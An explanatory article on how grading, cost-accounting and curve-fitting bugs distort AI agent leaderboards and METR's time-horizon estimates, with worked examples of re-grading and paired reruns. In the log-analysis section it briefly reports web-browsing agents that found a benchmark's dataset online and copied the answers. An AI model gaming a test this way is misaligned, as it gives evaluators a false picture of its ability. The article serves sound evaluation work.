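HAL also publishes what each run cost and plots accuracy against cost, so people can choose an agent that fits their budget. Its pipeline records model calls with a tracing tool that logs each layer of software separately. When a wrapper library calls a provider's library, the log can contain two entries for one response, each with the same number of tokens (the units of text that providers bill for). HAL's code added all the entries together, so it counted those calls twice.

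Whether the recorded usage was doubled depended on the route a run took through the software, which varied with the scaffold and the model's provider. Liu found that recorded usage was exactly double the real amount in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. Overall, the reported costs were 36.5% too high.

The pipeline doubled only some of the costs, so a customer couldn't trust comparisons between runs, as they could have if it had doubled them all. HAL listed one Claude Opus 4.1 run at $149.98, twice its actual cost of $74.99. It listed another run of the same model at $69.78. The first run was 2.15 times as expensive as the second if the pipeline doubled both costs, but only 7% more expensive if it doubled just the first. The second run could plausibly have cost either $69.78 or $34.89 for 50 airline tasks, and a customer can't tell which from the leaderboard row.

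HAL's researchers had already removed duplicate calls when they prepared transcripts for their own analysis, but the code that calculated the cost column still counted them.

### The grader's actions in the agent's record

To grade an episode, τ-bench resets the database, runs the reference solution and compares the outcome with the agent's. It runs that solution through the same function the agent used, which adds every action to a single list. HAL saved this list as a record of the agent's actions.

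Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 public airline records. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, but the record contains the complete reference solution, so a reader would think the agent did everything right.

This error does not change the published scores, but it damages any later work that relies on the records, such as a study of how often agents change bookings or a new model trained on the saved actions. Among records whose reference solution has at least two actions, replaying the stored actions reproduced the recorded result 70% of the time. This rose to 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions.

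The stray actions were also useful because they showed which episodes the grader had reached. Liu's first count of these episodes, in September 2026, missed 73 because Liu looked for the grader's actions only at the end of each record. When the Generalist transferred a customer to a human, its closing message came after the grader had run, so the grader's actions were in the middle of the record. Liu later posted a correction.

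### Three re-grades of τ²-bench

Re-grading means scoring saved attempts again with newer grading code, without running the model again. It takes little computation to apply a correction to old results this way, but re-grading is also a new measurement that can have its own errors. Liu re-graded saved τ²-bench attempts with four versions of the grading code and found three quite different outcomes.

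Release 1.0.1 corrected the grading of banking tasks, and its maintainers warned that banking scores from before and after the release weren't comparable. No pass became a failure in the attempts that Liu re-graded, so scores only rose, but some rose more than others. Across the official leaderboard's 17 submissions, the correction reversed 4 of 136 pairwise orderings and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The maintainers published the scores from before and after the change so that readers could see the differences.

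An earlier release, 1.0.0, changed the pass criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The changelog listed the changes but didn't warn that they affected comparisons. When Liu applied the new criteria to four older result files, 77 of 800 attempts changed result, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. The models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking. Someone who compares a re-graded file with one that still has its old grades could mistake a grading difference of several points for a difference in ability.

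The third case involves τ²-bench's telecom tasks. Both the agent and the simulated customer can use tools in τ²-bench, as AISBench's *tau2 bench* explains, so a replay has to restore both sets of tools. In solo mode, the agent works without a simulated customer. The re-grading command detects this mode by checking for one agent name. Four files came from a closely related solo agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt their environment without the customer's tools.

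Every action that needed those tools then returned a "not found" message. The command still produced a score, because release 1.0.1 had made replays more lenient to keep old files usable. It printed warnings about individual calls but no error. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one from 0.99 to 0.17. A file from the solo agent that the command did recognise kept its original score, which suggests that the name check caused the drops.

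An 82-point fall is easy to notice for anyone who still has the old score. The seven-point fall after the airline update is easier to miss because it looks like an ordinary correction, which it partly was.

### A bug fix that reversed a safety ranking

Similar problems occur outside customer service. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (Jiang, 2026) audited VLA-Arena, a benchmark in which AI models control a simulated robot. The benchmark reports a success rate and a safety cost, which rises when the robot touches an obstacle or an object falls. Readers take a lower cost to mean a safer model.

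The older grader compared objects' positions with the wrong starting positions. When Jiang tested it with a robot that never moved, it wrongly recorded a fall in all 1,950 checks of stationary objects. The current grader recorded no false falls in 5,720 checks across all the objects.

The older grader checked for falls only after the robot had completed its task, so a model paid the false penalty only when it succeeded. The model π₀ succeeded in 89% of episodes on one set of tasks, and SmolVLA in 36%. Jiang scored the same recorded episodes with both graders:

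| Average safety cost | π₀ | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Older grader | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Current grader | 1.1 | 15.3 |

The faulty check applied to both models, but it lowered the more successful model's score more often. Without the fall penalty, the gap between the models under the older grader almost disappears.

The current grader's results do not show that π₀ is safer. The grader adds up contact penalties at every step and also penalizes falls in failed episodes, so a model that fails often receives a higher total penalty. Jiang treats neither order as a valid safety ranking.

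VLA-Arena's developers had labelled the revision a "non-breaking change", which normally means that existing results still stand. Of the leaderboard's 30 entries, 26 fit an arithmetic pattern that the older grader produces, and nobody had re-scored them. The version that users install by default still contained the old check.

Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show users what to do with old results. A change in the first number means they should run the agents again, a change in the second means they should re-grade saved attempts, and a change in the third means they can keep their results. This scheme would have helped VLA-Arena's users only if its developers had realised that their fix affected scores.

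### How sensible choices combine into silent errors

Each error Liu found could have come from a decision that seemed reasonable. Adding up every logged call is a natural way to avoid missing any. Grading an episode after it ends makes sense, and running the reference solution in the real booking system shows most faithfully what the database should contain. Lenient replays keep old results usable after tools change.

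These errors came from how components interacted. The tracing tool logged one call at two layers of software, and HAL's cost code added up both entries. The Generalist ended conversations in a way that τ-bench's developers hadn't planned for. Different people wrote these components at different times, so a reviewer who read only one of them would probably have approved it.

The errors weren't obvious from the results either, because a missing grade becomes a zero and zeros are common. Repeating the evaluation wouldn't necessarily have exposed them, because the same code reproduces the same error. HAL had marked every row on its airline page as verified, meaning that its team had reproduced the result. Liu found the errors by recalculating published numbers from the underlying records, which was possible only because HAL and τ²-bench had released those records.

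### Correcting results that are already public

Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. On 7 October, HAL's maintainers replied that they had reproduced all three, and they had already added notes to the leaderboard. In the notes, they describe the Generalist's airline scores as a lower bound that isn't directly comparable with Tool-Calling's, warn that the cost errors are uneven, and tell users to remove the reference actions before analysing the records.

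The numbers stayed the same. By 3 November, HAL hadn't recalculated the costs, and the saved files still contained the grader's actions. The τ²-bench maintainers hadn't replied to Liu's report, and a volunteer's fix for the solo-mode check was still waiting for approval.

HAL had already removed the results of a third scaffold, Few-Shot, in December 2025, after its team discovered that the scaffold's worked examples included tasks from the test. Removal made sense there because nobody could recover a fair score from those runs. The Generalist's attempts were sound and only lacked grades, so re-grading them preserves more information than deleting them.

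A note on a web page also doesn't reach people who downloaded the files earlier or copied a score into a paper. Liu suggests storing a list of known errors inside the dataset, with the affected records and the rule for correcting them, so that anyone who downloads the data also gets the correction.

Liu's audit covers two leaderboards, which is too few to estimate how common such errors are. The reason to expect them on other leaderboards is the way evaluators build these pipelines. None of the errors changes broad conclusions about which generation of models is stronger, but they matter to someone choosing between two scaffolds or comparing prices. Grading every episode reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise orderings (about one in seven) among HAL's 27 Generalist and Tool-Calling runs.

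## Judging the effect on time horizons and capability trends

A leaderboard score is an average, so a bug that affects 2% of the tasks can move it by at most two points. A time horizon has no such limit. It is the task length, measured in human working time, at which a model is expected to succeed about half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to a model's results on about 230 tasks, and a few wrong results can change the curve's slope. False failures can even raise the estimate, making a model look more capable.

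### From passes and failures to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR first establishes how long each task takes a skilled person. It usually pays professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, but for some tasks it uses an estimate. The tasks take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. A model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure.

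METR models the chance of success on a task of length t as:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

The fit gives each model its own h and β. The formula is easier to read as odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

When t equals h, the odds of success are even, so h is the time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. Halving the odds takes a task twice as long if β is 1 and four times as long if β is 0.5. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the task length at which the odds are 4 to 1, which is h / 4^(1/β).

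Suppose a small suite contains only 15-minute and four-hour tasks, and a model passes 80% of its attempts at the short tasks and 20% at the long ones. Its odds of success are then 4 to 1 and 1 to 4. The odds fall 16-fold as the task length grows 16-fold, so β is 1. The odds are even at four times 15 minutes, so the horizon is one hour.

A real suite has tasks of many lengths, and no curve of this shape passes through every result, so the software picks the h and β that make the recorded results most probable. It also gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other, so 16 similar tasks count as much as four unrelated ones. A bug in a task unlike any other therefore has four times the influence of the same bug in one of those 16.

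### How false failures can raise the estimate

Now suppose a bug in the small suite marks one in twelve successful attempts at 15-minute tasks as failures. The model's recorded pass rate on those tasks drops from 80% to 73%, and its time horizon falls from 60 minutes to 48.

The same bug has the opposite effect on a stronger model. Suppose that without the bug, this model would pass 97% of the 15-minute tasks (odds of 32 to 1) and 67% of the four-hour ones (2 to 1). Its slope is also 1, and its horizon is eight hours, twice the length of the longest task in the suite. The bug lowers its pass rate on the short tasks to 89% (8 to 1). The odds now fall only fourfold between the two lengths, so β drops to 0.5. The flatter curve reaches even odds at 16 hours, so the false failures have doubled the estimated horizon. The 80% horizon falls from two hours to one.

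The bug affected both models at the same rate, but it increased the difference between their time horizons from eightfold to twentyfold. An error that affects two models equally can therefore widen the gap between their time horizons and make progress look faster than it was, even though it narrows the gap between their plain scores.

The same thing happens with hundreds of tasks, and the way the software measures fit makes the effect stronger. If the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance of success on an easy task, a failure there counts ten times as heavily against the curve as a failure on a task with a 50% chance. The software flattens the curve to give such failures a higher probability. There are too few long tasks to constrain the other end of the curve, so the time horizon gets longer.

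As a test, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours. These figures imply that β rose from about 0.6 to 0.9. No other model's horizon fell substantially, probably because Opus 4.6's horizon was the closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

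METR didn't attribute those short-task failures to bugs, and models do sometimes make mistakes on easy tasks. But a crashed container affects the fitted curve in the same way as a model's mistake. Anyone who fixes a crash on easy tasks should therefore refit the curve before saying whether the time horizon will rise or fall.

Other curves are less sensitive to this. METR tried one that never predicts more than 99.5% success, and another that gives every model the same slope. The same-slope curve was best at predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Opus 4.6's time horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across all the reasonable methods METR tried.

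Broken tasks distort time horizon estimates most at high reliability levels. If a few of them held every model's pass rate at 98%, the estimated 99% horizon would be zero for all models, as one of the original paper's main authors points out in a note for METR.

### The regularisation mistake

Until March 2026, METR's own software flattened the curves slightly because it used regularisation, a common technique that penalises extreme values in a fit. The software subtracted β² from the quantity it maximised, which favoured shallow slopes for no good reason. On 3 March, METR made the penalty negligible by changing one setting from 10 to 100,000.

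The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. It tended to raise weak models' horizons, which the mistake had made too short, as in the two-model example. The mistake had therefore made the trend a little too steep.

METR's January estimates can be used to calculate how much steeper an error in recent time horizons would make the trend look. They run from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is about 6.5 doublings. Suppose each doubling took 131 days. If the last estimate was 25% too high, the first was right and the error grew steadily in between, there were really 6.2 doublings, and each took about 138 days. Either figure fits the description "doubling every four or five months".

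### A revision that mixed repairs with new tasks

METR could easily isolate the effect of the mistake in the fit by running the old and new code on the same results. The effect of task repairs is much harder to isolate because METR made them alongside other changes. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the original suite of 170 tasks with one of 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, and moved to different evaluation software at the same time. The removals and updates mostly dealt with confusing instructions, tasks that were easy to cheat on and errors in scoring. The added tasks had passed METR's quality checks since the first paper.

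| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 because the estimates for older models went down and those for recent models went up. Changing every estimate by the same factor would have left the trend's slope unchanged. The new estimates imply annual growth of 6.9-fold rather than 4.6-fold, although no model had changed. METR also estimated only 14 models on the new suite, compared with 33 on the old one, so the two trends aren't fitted to exactly the same set of models.

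METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. If so, much of the shift comes from changing the test's design, and only part of it from correcting errors. Citing the 55% rise for GPT-5 as the effect of fixing bugs would be wrong.

To separate the effect of the repairs from that of the added tasks, an evaluator would estimate each model's time horizon three times: on the old suite, on the old suite with the repairs and removals, and on the full new suite. The difference between the first two estimates is the effect of the repairs and removals, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the additions. For 13 of the 53 updated tasks, METR changed only the estimate of how long a person would take, so the evaluator could reuse the saved results instead of running the models again.

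The old doubling time had a 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, which barely includes the new figure. This doesn't show that the change was due to chance, because the interval describes how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

### Moving from Vivaria to Inspect

METR separately checked the effect of switching from Vivaria, the evaluation software it built for itself in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source equivalent from AISI. It ran three models on both suites with both programs. This check is a good model for the comparison that is missing for the repairs.

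| Estimated horizon (minutes) | Old suite, Vivaria | Old suite, Inspect | New suite, Vivaria | New suite, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The choice of program hardly affects time horizons on the new suite, but on the old one, o3's horizon was 17% lower with Inspect than with Vivaria, and GPT-4o's was 35% lower. Moving to the new suite therefore appeared to raise o3's horizon by 23% with Vivaria and by 53% with Inspect. Some of that difference must be chance variation between runs, so even this careful design can't precisely measure the effect of the new tasks on a single model.

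METR also compared five models' results task by task on the old suite. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria, which suggests that the instructions or tools in its scaffold suited them slightly better. Only three tasks differed significantly, fewer than the eight or so expected by chance among 170 tests at the 5% level, so there was no sign that a few broken tasks caused the gap.

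Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated time horizon was 34% longer with Inspect (164 minutes) than with Vivaria (122 minutes), even though its task scores did not differ significantly between the two programs. When a model's horizon changes after a software update, the task scores are a better place to look for a bug than the horizon itself.

### Converting errors into calendar time

An error of 20% or 55% means little until it is set beside the speed of progress. The conversion is:

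days of progress = doubling time × log₂(larger estimate / smaller estimate)

It matters whether a percentage is measured against the old estimate or the corrected one. If a correction lowers an estimate by 20%, the old figure was 25% too high, since 1/0.8 is 1.25. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 25% overestimate equals 42 days of progress, while a 20% overestimate equals 34 days.

| Change in the estimate | Ratio | Days at a 131-day doubling time | Days at a 196-day doubling time |
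|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effect of the regularisation fix | 1.25 | 42 | 63 |
| Opus 4.6 with every short task passed (12 hours to 9) | 1.33 | 54 | 81 |
| GPT-5 after the suite revision | 1.55 | 83 | 124 |
| Any estimate off by a factor of two | 2 | 131 | 196 |

The last column uses METR's doubling time for the whole period since 2019. When models improve faster, the same percentage change in time horizon corresponds to fewer days of progress.

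These numbers are small compared with the uncertainty METR already reports. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6's 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.6 doublings, or nearly 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. GPT-5's interval on the new suite, 117 to 480 minutes, covers almost nine months. Most of this uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite. As with paired scores, comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. Even so, METR's note says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

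The conversion also assumes that every doubling of the time horizon is equally hard, but Fithian (2026) found otherwise in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He refitted results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AI models, difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

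The two GPT-4 estimates may have been so unstable partly because both lie in the flat region, where a slight change in pass rates corresponds to a large change in task length. Halving an estimate there is weaker evidence about a model's ability than halving one at five hours.

### When the suite runs out of hard tasks

A time horizon estimate is most reliable when the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. By early 2026, there were few tasks left that were longer than the best models' horizons. The revised suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of those. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes longer than 30. Cotra counted 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once.

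METR's check of its public tasks shows that just four tasks can greatly affect a time horizon estimate. When METR left out the 34 tasks whose solutions are public, Opus 4.6's estimate fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' estimates changed by no more than 10%. On the public tasks that Opus 4.5 had not already mastered, Opus 4.6's gains came almost entirely from four long research-engineering tasks. On one of them, Opus 4.5 failed every attempt and Opus 4.6 passed every one. METR found no sign of cheating or memorised answers, and thinks the model is good at this type of work. But if the grader for those four tasks had been faulty, the fault could have accounted for several hours of the original estimate.

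Gaps in the suite also affected an earlier estimate. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR estimated its horizon at 59 minutes. The estimate was held down by the model's failures in the two-to-four-hour range, where it failed all six samples, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A bug in those few tasks could have had the same effect.

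METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. When METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That wording was sensible because the claim would still hold if a correction moved the central estimate from 20 hours to 16, for example.

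METR has since built harder tests, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented its new measurements in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that the exponential trend continues. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 25% overestimate of the horizon equals about 35 days of progress.

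Adding longer tasks fixes the shortage of tasks at the top of the range, but once again makes new estimates not directly comparable with earlier ones. An increase from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a 40-hour week is 1.7 doublings. If the new tasks raised estimates by the same proportion as the January revision raised GPT-5's, they would account for more than a third of that gain. Running one older model on both suites would measure the effect of changing the tasks.

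### What survives: the trend or the newest point

A bug can't easily overturn the long-run trend. Horizons grew about 90-fold from the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, and an error that multiplies every estimate by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by varying the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

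Errors that grow with task length are more serious because only the newest models' horizons depend heavily on the longest tasks. Most of those tasks have estimated rather than measured completion times, and METR found that 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are also more likely to be too high, because an extreme value in noisy data is often partly error. Using one method, METR estimates that correcting for this could lower the frontier models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. If METR has overestimated the length of the long tasks, those errors account for part of the apparent acceleration in 2025.

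Claims about a single new model are much more fragile. METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026. Five days later, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said the latest results had "turned the dial from feverish to panicked". The regularisation fix came the following week. Opus 4.6 still had the longest horizon afterwards, but the estimated number of hours changed.

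A doubling time estimated from two neighbouring models is even less reliable. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. That implies a doubling every 60 days. Using the nine-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 from METR's short-task test instead gives 90 days. If horizons had kept doubling every 131 days, Opus 4.6 would have had a horizon of about 7.5 hours, which is well inside the interval around its estimate.

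People who argued in early 2026 that progress had sped up were relying on more than two models, but some of their evidence came from the change of suite. *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes growth of about 10-fold a year, against roughly threefold before 2024, and treats the faster estimates as the most important news in the January revision. The revision did shorten METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024, from 109 days to 89. However, the old suite already showed growth of about 10-fold a year over that period, so the case for some acceleration doesn't depend on the revision, although the apparent size of the acceleration does.

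*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the data fit both a steady exponential and an accelerating curve. The steady exponential predicted a one-month horizon in September 2028, and one accelerating curve predicted it in November 2027, with overlapping uncertainty. A horizon of one working week in late 2026, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach a working month around the middle of 2027. That favours the faster curves, provided that hours on the new suite are comparable with hours on the old one.

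*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. The assessment used a capability index rather than time horizons, so a fault in METR's curve fitting or its longest tasks could not have produced that result.

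## Measuring a bug's effect: logs, re-grading and paired reruns

METR could measure the effect of its regularisation mistake by running the old and new code on the same results. With most bugs, someone first has to notice that something is wrong, find the affected attempts and decide whether they are still usable.

### Signs that something is broken

Tasks that no model passes are the obvious place to start looking for bugs. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gathered 1,311 tasks that leading models rarely passed and used an AI auditor to cut them to 307. Human reviewers still rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. In all four GAIA2 benchmark tasks that reached the reviewers, the software never triggered the simulated events the grader was waiting for, so every attempt timed out regardless of what the agent did.

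An evaluator can also test a grader by submitting work whose correct grade is known. The reference solution should pass, and an agent that does nothing should fail. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) reports this check on 142 coding tasks at Meta. The grader passed the programmers' own patches every time, and never passed a patch that only added a comment or one from another task. Patches containing only the first half of the changed files passed 8% to 28% of the time, which is harder to interpret because half a repair is sometimes enough.

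*Veritas* (2026) reports a finer version of this test on the coding benchmark DeepSWE. On 36 of 106 tasks, the reference patch still earned full marks with one piece removed. Some of those pieces may not have mattered, but an agent could leave out one that did and still pass.

A score that differs from a published one for the same setup is another warning sign, and it led Anthropic to discover its memory problem. Shi and colleagues routinely check for such differences when they move a benchmark to their own software, by running the same agent and model on both versions and comparing the average scores.

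Some signs of a bug appear only in the pattern of results. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests reading the logs of successes that took suspiciously few steps, and of attempts by models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

HAL's grading and cost errors produced numbers that looked normal, so the quick checks belong in every evaluation, including those that seem to have gone well.

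### The order of investigation

Once there is a suspect, the work goes in this order:

1. Write down the conclusion and its margin before changing anything.
2. Find every affected attempt, for every model, among passes as well as failures. This usually means turning the fault into something searchable, such as an error message, a software version or a grading rule.
3. Decide whether the fault acted during the attempt or only at grading.
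4. Re-grade the saved attempts if it acted only at grading. Rerun the models if their behaviour could have differed.
5. Compare the old and new results task by task.
6. Report both.

The investigation can often end after step 2, because the fault touched too few attempts to overturn the conclusion.

Step 3 depends on whether the agent could have noticed any difference between the buggy and fixed versions of the task. A missing program, a short time limit or an ambiguous instruction changes what the agent does next. A rounding rule in a hidden test affects only the grade, unless the agent can run the test itself or try again after a failed submission. In that case, the rule may have led the agent to change a correct answer, and re-grading the final file won't undo that change.

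Re-grading requires the agents' saved work. Shahidi and colleagues had not stored the patches that agents wrote while the benchmarks were being built, so they had to run the models again to test other graders.

A sensible first step is to re-grade the saved attempts with the old method and check whether the results match. Liu did this for the 1,951 airline records that had reached the grader and reproduced every stored result. When a model is the judge, some results will change even without a fix. On the tool-use benchmark MCP-Atlas, *Veritas* found that the official judge changed its verdict on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks. Grading everything twice with the old judge shows how much of a later change comes from this inconsistency.

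A model's results vary by chance between runs, so rerunning only the tasks it failed can raise its score but not lower it. Suppose a model fails 40 of 100 tasks but has a 20% chance of passing each of them on another try. Rerunning those 40 and keeping the new passes adds about eight points, even if no bug was fixed. A paired rerun avoids this bias by running the same model on the same tasks with and without the bug, including tasks the model passed the first time.

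### What logs catch that scores miss

A log records what the agent received, what it did and how the grader judged it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where logs showed that a score overstated or understated an agent's ability. Some web-browsing agents, asked to research factual questions, found the benchmark's own dataset on a public site and copied the answers. Researchers at the AI research organisation Transluce raised a cybersecurity score by 10% just by installing Python packages that the standard setup lacked. AISI found that some failures on a cybersecurity test were refusals, in which the model stopped or drifted away from the task, so those failures don't show that it lacked the skill.

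Kirgis and colleagues then examined τ-bench's airline tasks. They began with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks that stronger agents failed relatively more often. They used two models to read the failed attempts, and they checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had an expected answer that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

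Excluding those 25 tasks raised the average score of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%, on a strict measure that estimates how often an agent would pass a task five times out of five. This implies that the agents averaged only about 1.6% on the excluded tasks. Scores would be that low if the tasks were broken, but also if the search started from tasks that almost no agent passes, so the hand checks are better evidence of faults than the rise in the average. The two models were also instructed to stop at any attempt not marked as a failure, so this search could not find false passes, which τ-bench is known to have.

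Plain text search is a good start for finding affected attempts. Dubois and colleagues suggest searching for strings such as "command not found" and "permission denied". Faults without a fixed wording are harder to find this way. When they searched a cybersecurity evaluation for refusals using "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", they found a few but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. They then switched to using a model to read whole attempts. They also recommend checking some of the attempts that a search did not flag, because this is the only way to find out what it missed.

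An error logged during a failed run may not have caused the failure. Kirgis and colleagues recommend first comparing how often a log feature appears in successful and failed runs. If a missing-program message is equally common in both, agents are probably working around it.

### What automated auditors are good for

Thousands of logs are too many to read by hand, so evaluators increasingly use models to read them. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models compare each task's instruction, reference solution, grader and environment. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, they found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators later confirmed. One instruction specified a heart recording sampled at 1,000 Hz, but the reference solution read a different file sampled at 100 Hz. Several rounds of human review had missed the mismatch. Using five models to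 audit 50 tasks from another benchmark cost under $15.

That is cheap enough to do before every release, but the auditor is not reliable enough to decide which tasks to delete. On the τ-bench airline tasks, GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues judged faulty, but also 12 of the 25 they judged sound, so deleting every flagged task would have removed nearly half of the sound ones. Human judgement is not a perfect standard either, since a separate manual review by Amazon researchers agreed with theirs on 41 of the 50 tasks.

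Tu and colleagues warn that their system's confidence labels are not calibrated, so an expert still needs to check a finding labeled "confirmed". It's better to have the auditor produce something that a computer can run, such as a wrong answer that passes, than to rely on these labels. *Veritas* describes giving each finding to a second model that tries to refute it, and counts a defect as confirmed only after an actual submission has exposed it. By that standard, 27 of 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one.

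Auditors also need the logs of agents' attempts. When Wang and colleagues' auditor read only the task files, it caught on average about half of the major issues it reported when it could also read the logs.

### A worked example with 100 tasks

Suppose models A and B each attempt 100 tasks once. A passes 58 and B passes 67, so the evaluator records the claim that B is better by nine tasks. Their results differ on 19 tasks, so in a paired comparison B's lead is just over two standard errors.

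The fault first shows up when the reference solutions fail on four tasks. An update to the containers has removed a small program for reading data files. The logs show the resulting error message in attempts on 15 tasks, because agents try to use the program more often than the reference solutions do. Fifteen is more than nine, so the fault could overturn the claim. A passed two of the 15 tasks and B passed ten, apparently because B tends to write its own file reader while A keeps looking for the missing program.

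The fault changed what the agents did, so re-grading can't measure its effect. The evaluator instead runs both models on all 15 tasks again, five times with the program missing and five times with it installed. Without the program, A passes 10 of 75 attempts and B passes 50, the same rates as in the original run. With it, A passes 65 and B passes 55. Averaged over the five attempts, A passes 13 tasks instead of two, and B passes 11 instead of ten. A now scores 69 and B 68.

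Someone who expected A to win would happily stop here. But the evaluator had planned from the start to read 20 random passes from each model, and one of A's is an unfinished report. It passed because the grader checks only that the file exists. Six tasks use that check, none of them among the 15. This fault acted only at grading, so the evaluator corrects the check and re-grades both models' saved files. A loses five passes and B loses two. (A random sample of 20 from A's 58 original passes had an 89% chance of including at least one of the five.)

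| Result on 100 tasks | Model A | Model B | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first recorded | 58 | 67 | B by 9 |
| With the program restored | 69 | 68 | A by 1 |
| With the file check corrected too | 64 | 66 | B by 2 |

The models now disagree on 12 of the 85 tasks outside the rerun, and the standard error of B's lead is about 3.6 points. B is ahead, as it was at the start, but there is no longer evidence that B is better, and there is none that A is better either. Stopping after the first repair would have put A's score five points too high.

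### Simulating an error that nobody has measured

When the saved attempts are gone, or a rerun would cost more than the answer is worth, the evaluator can still test how fragile the conclusion is. They can change recorded grades at random, recalculate the result, repeat this thousands of times and count how often the conclusion changes.

Suppose model A passes 60 of 100 tasks, model B passes 66, and a spot check suggests that about a tenth of recorded failures are false. If each failure is turned into a pass with 10% probability for both models, B stays ahead in 97% of repetitions. That result would be falsely reassuring if false failures were more common for A than for B. With 20% of A's failures false and 5% of B's, A leads in 46% of repetitions, B leads in 40%, and the rest are ties.

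Simulations in medicine show the same pattern. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* reports a median error of 1% to 3% in the estimated effect when a test misses infections equally often in vaccinated and unvaccinated people and gives no false positives. When the test detected 97.5% of infections among vaccinated people and 92.5% among the unvaccinated, the median estimate was 9% too high. Swapping those two rates made it 4% too low.

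The error rates have to come from outside the results. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* explains that researchers have to specify them in advance, usually from validation studies. For a benchmark, that means hand-checking a sample of passes and failures from each model. A small sample gives only a rough rate. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* describes carrying that uncertainty through to the result by drawing the validation estimates at random in each repetition.

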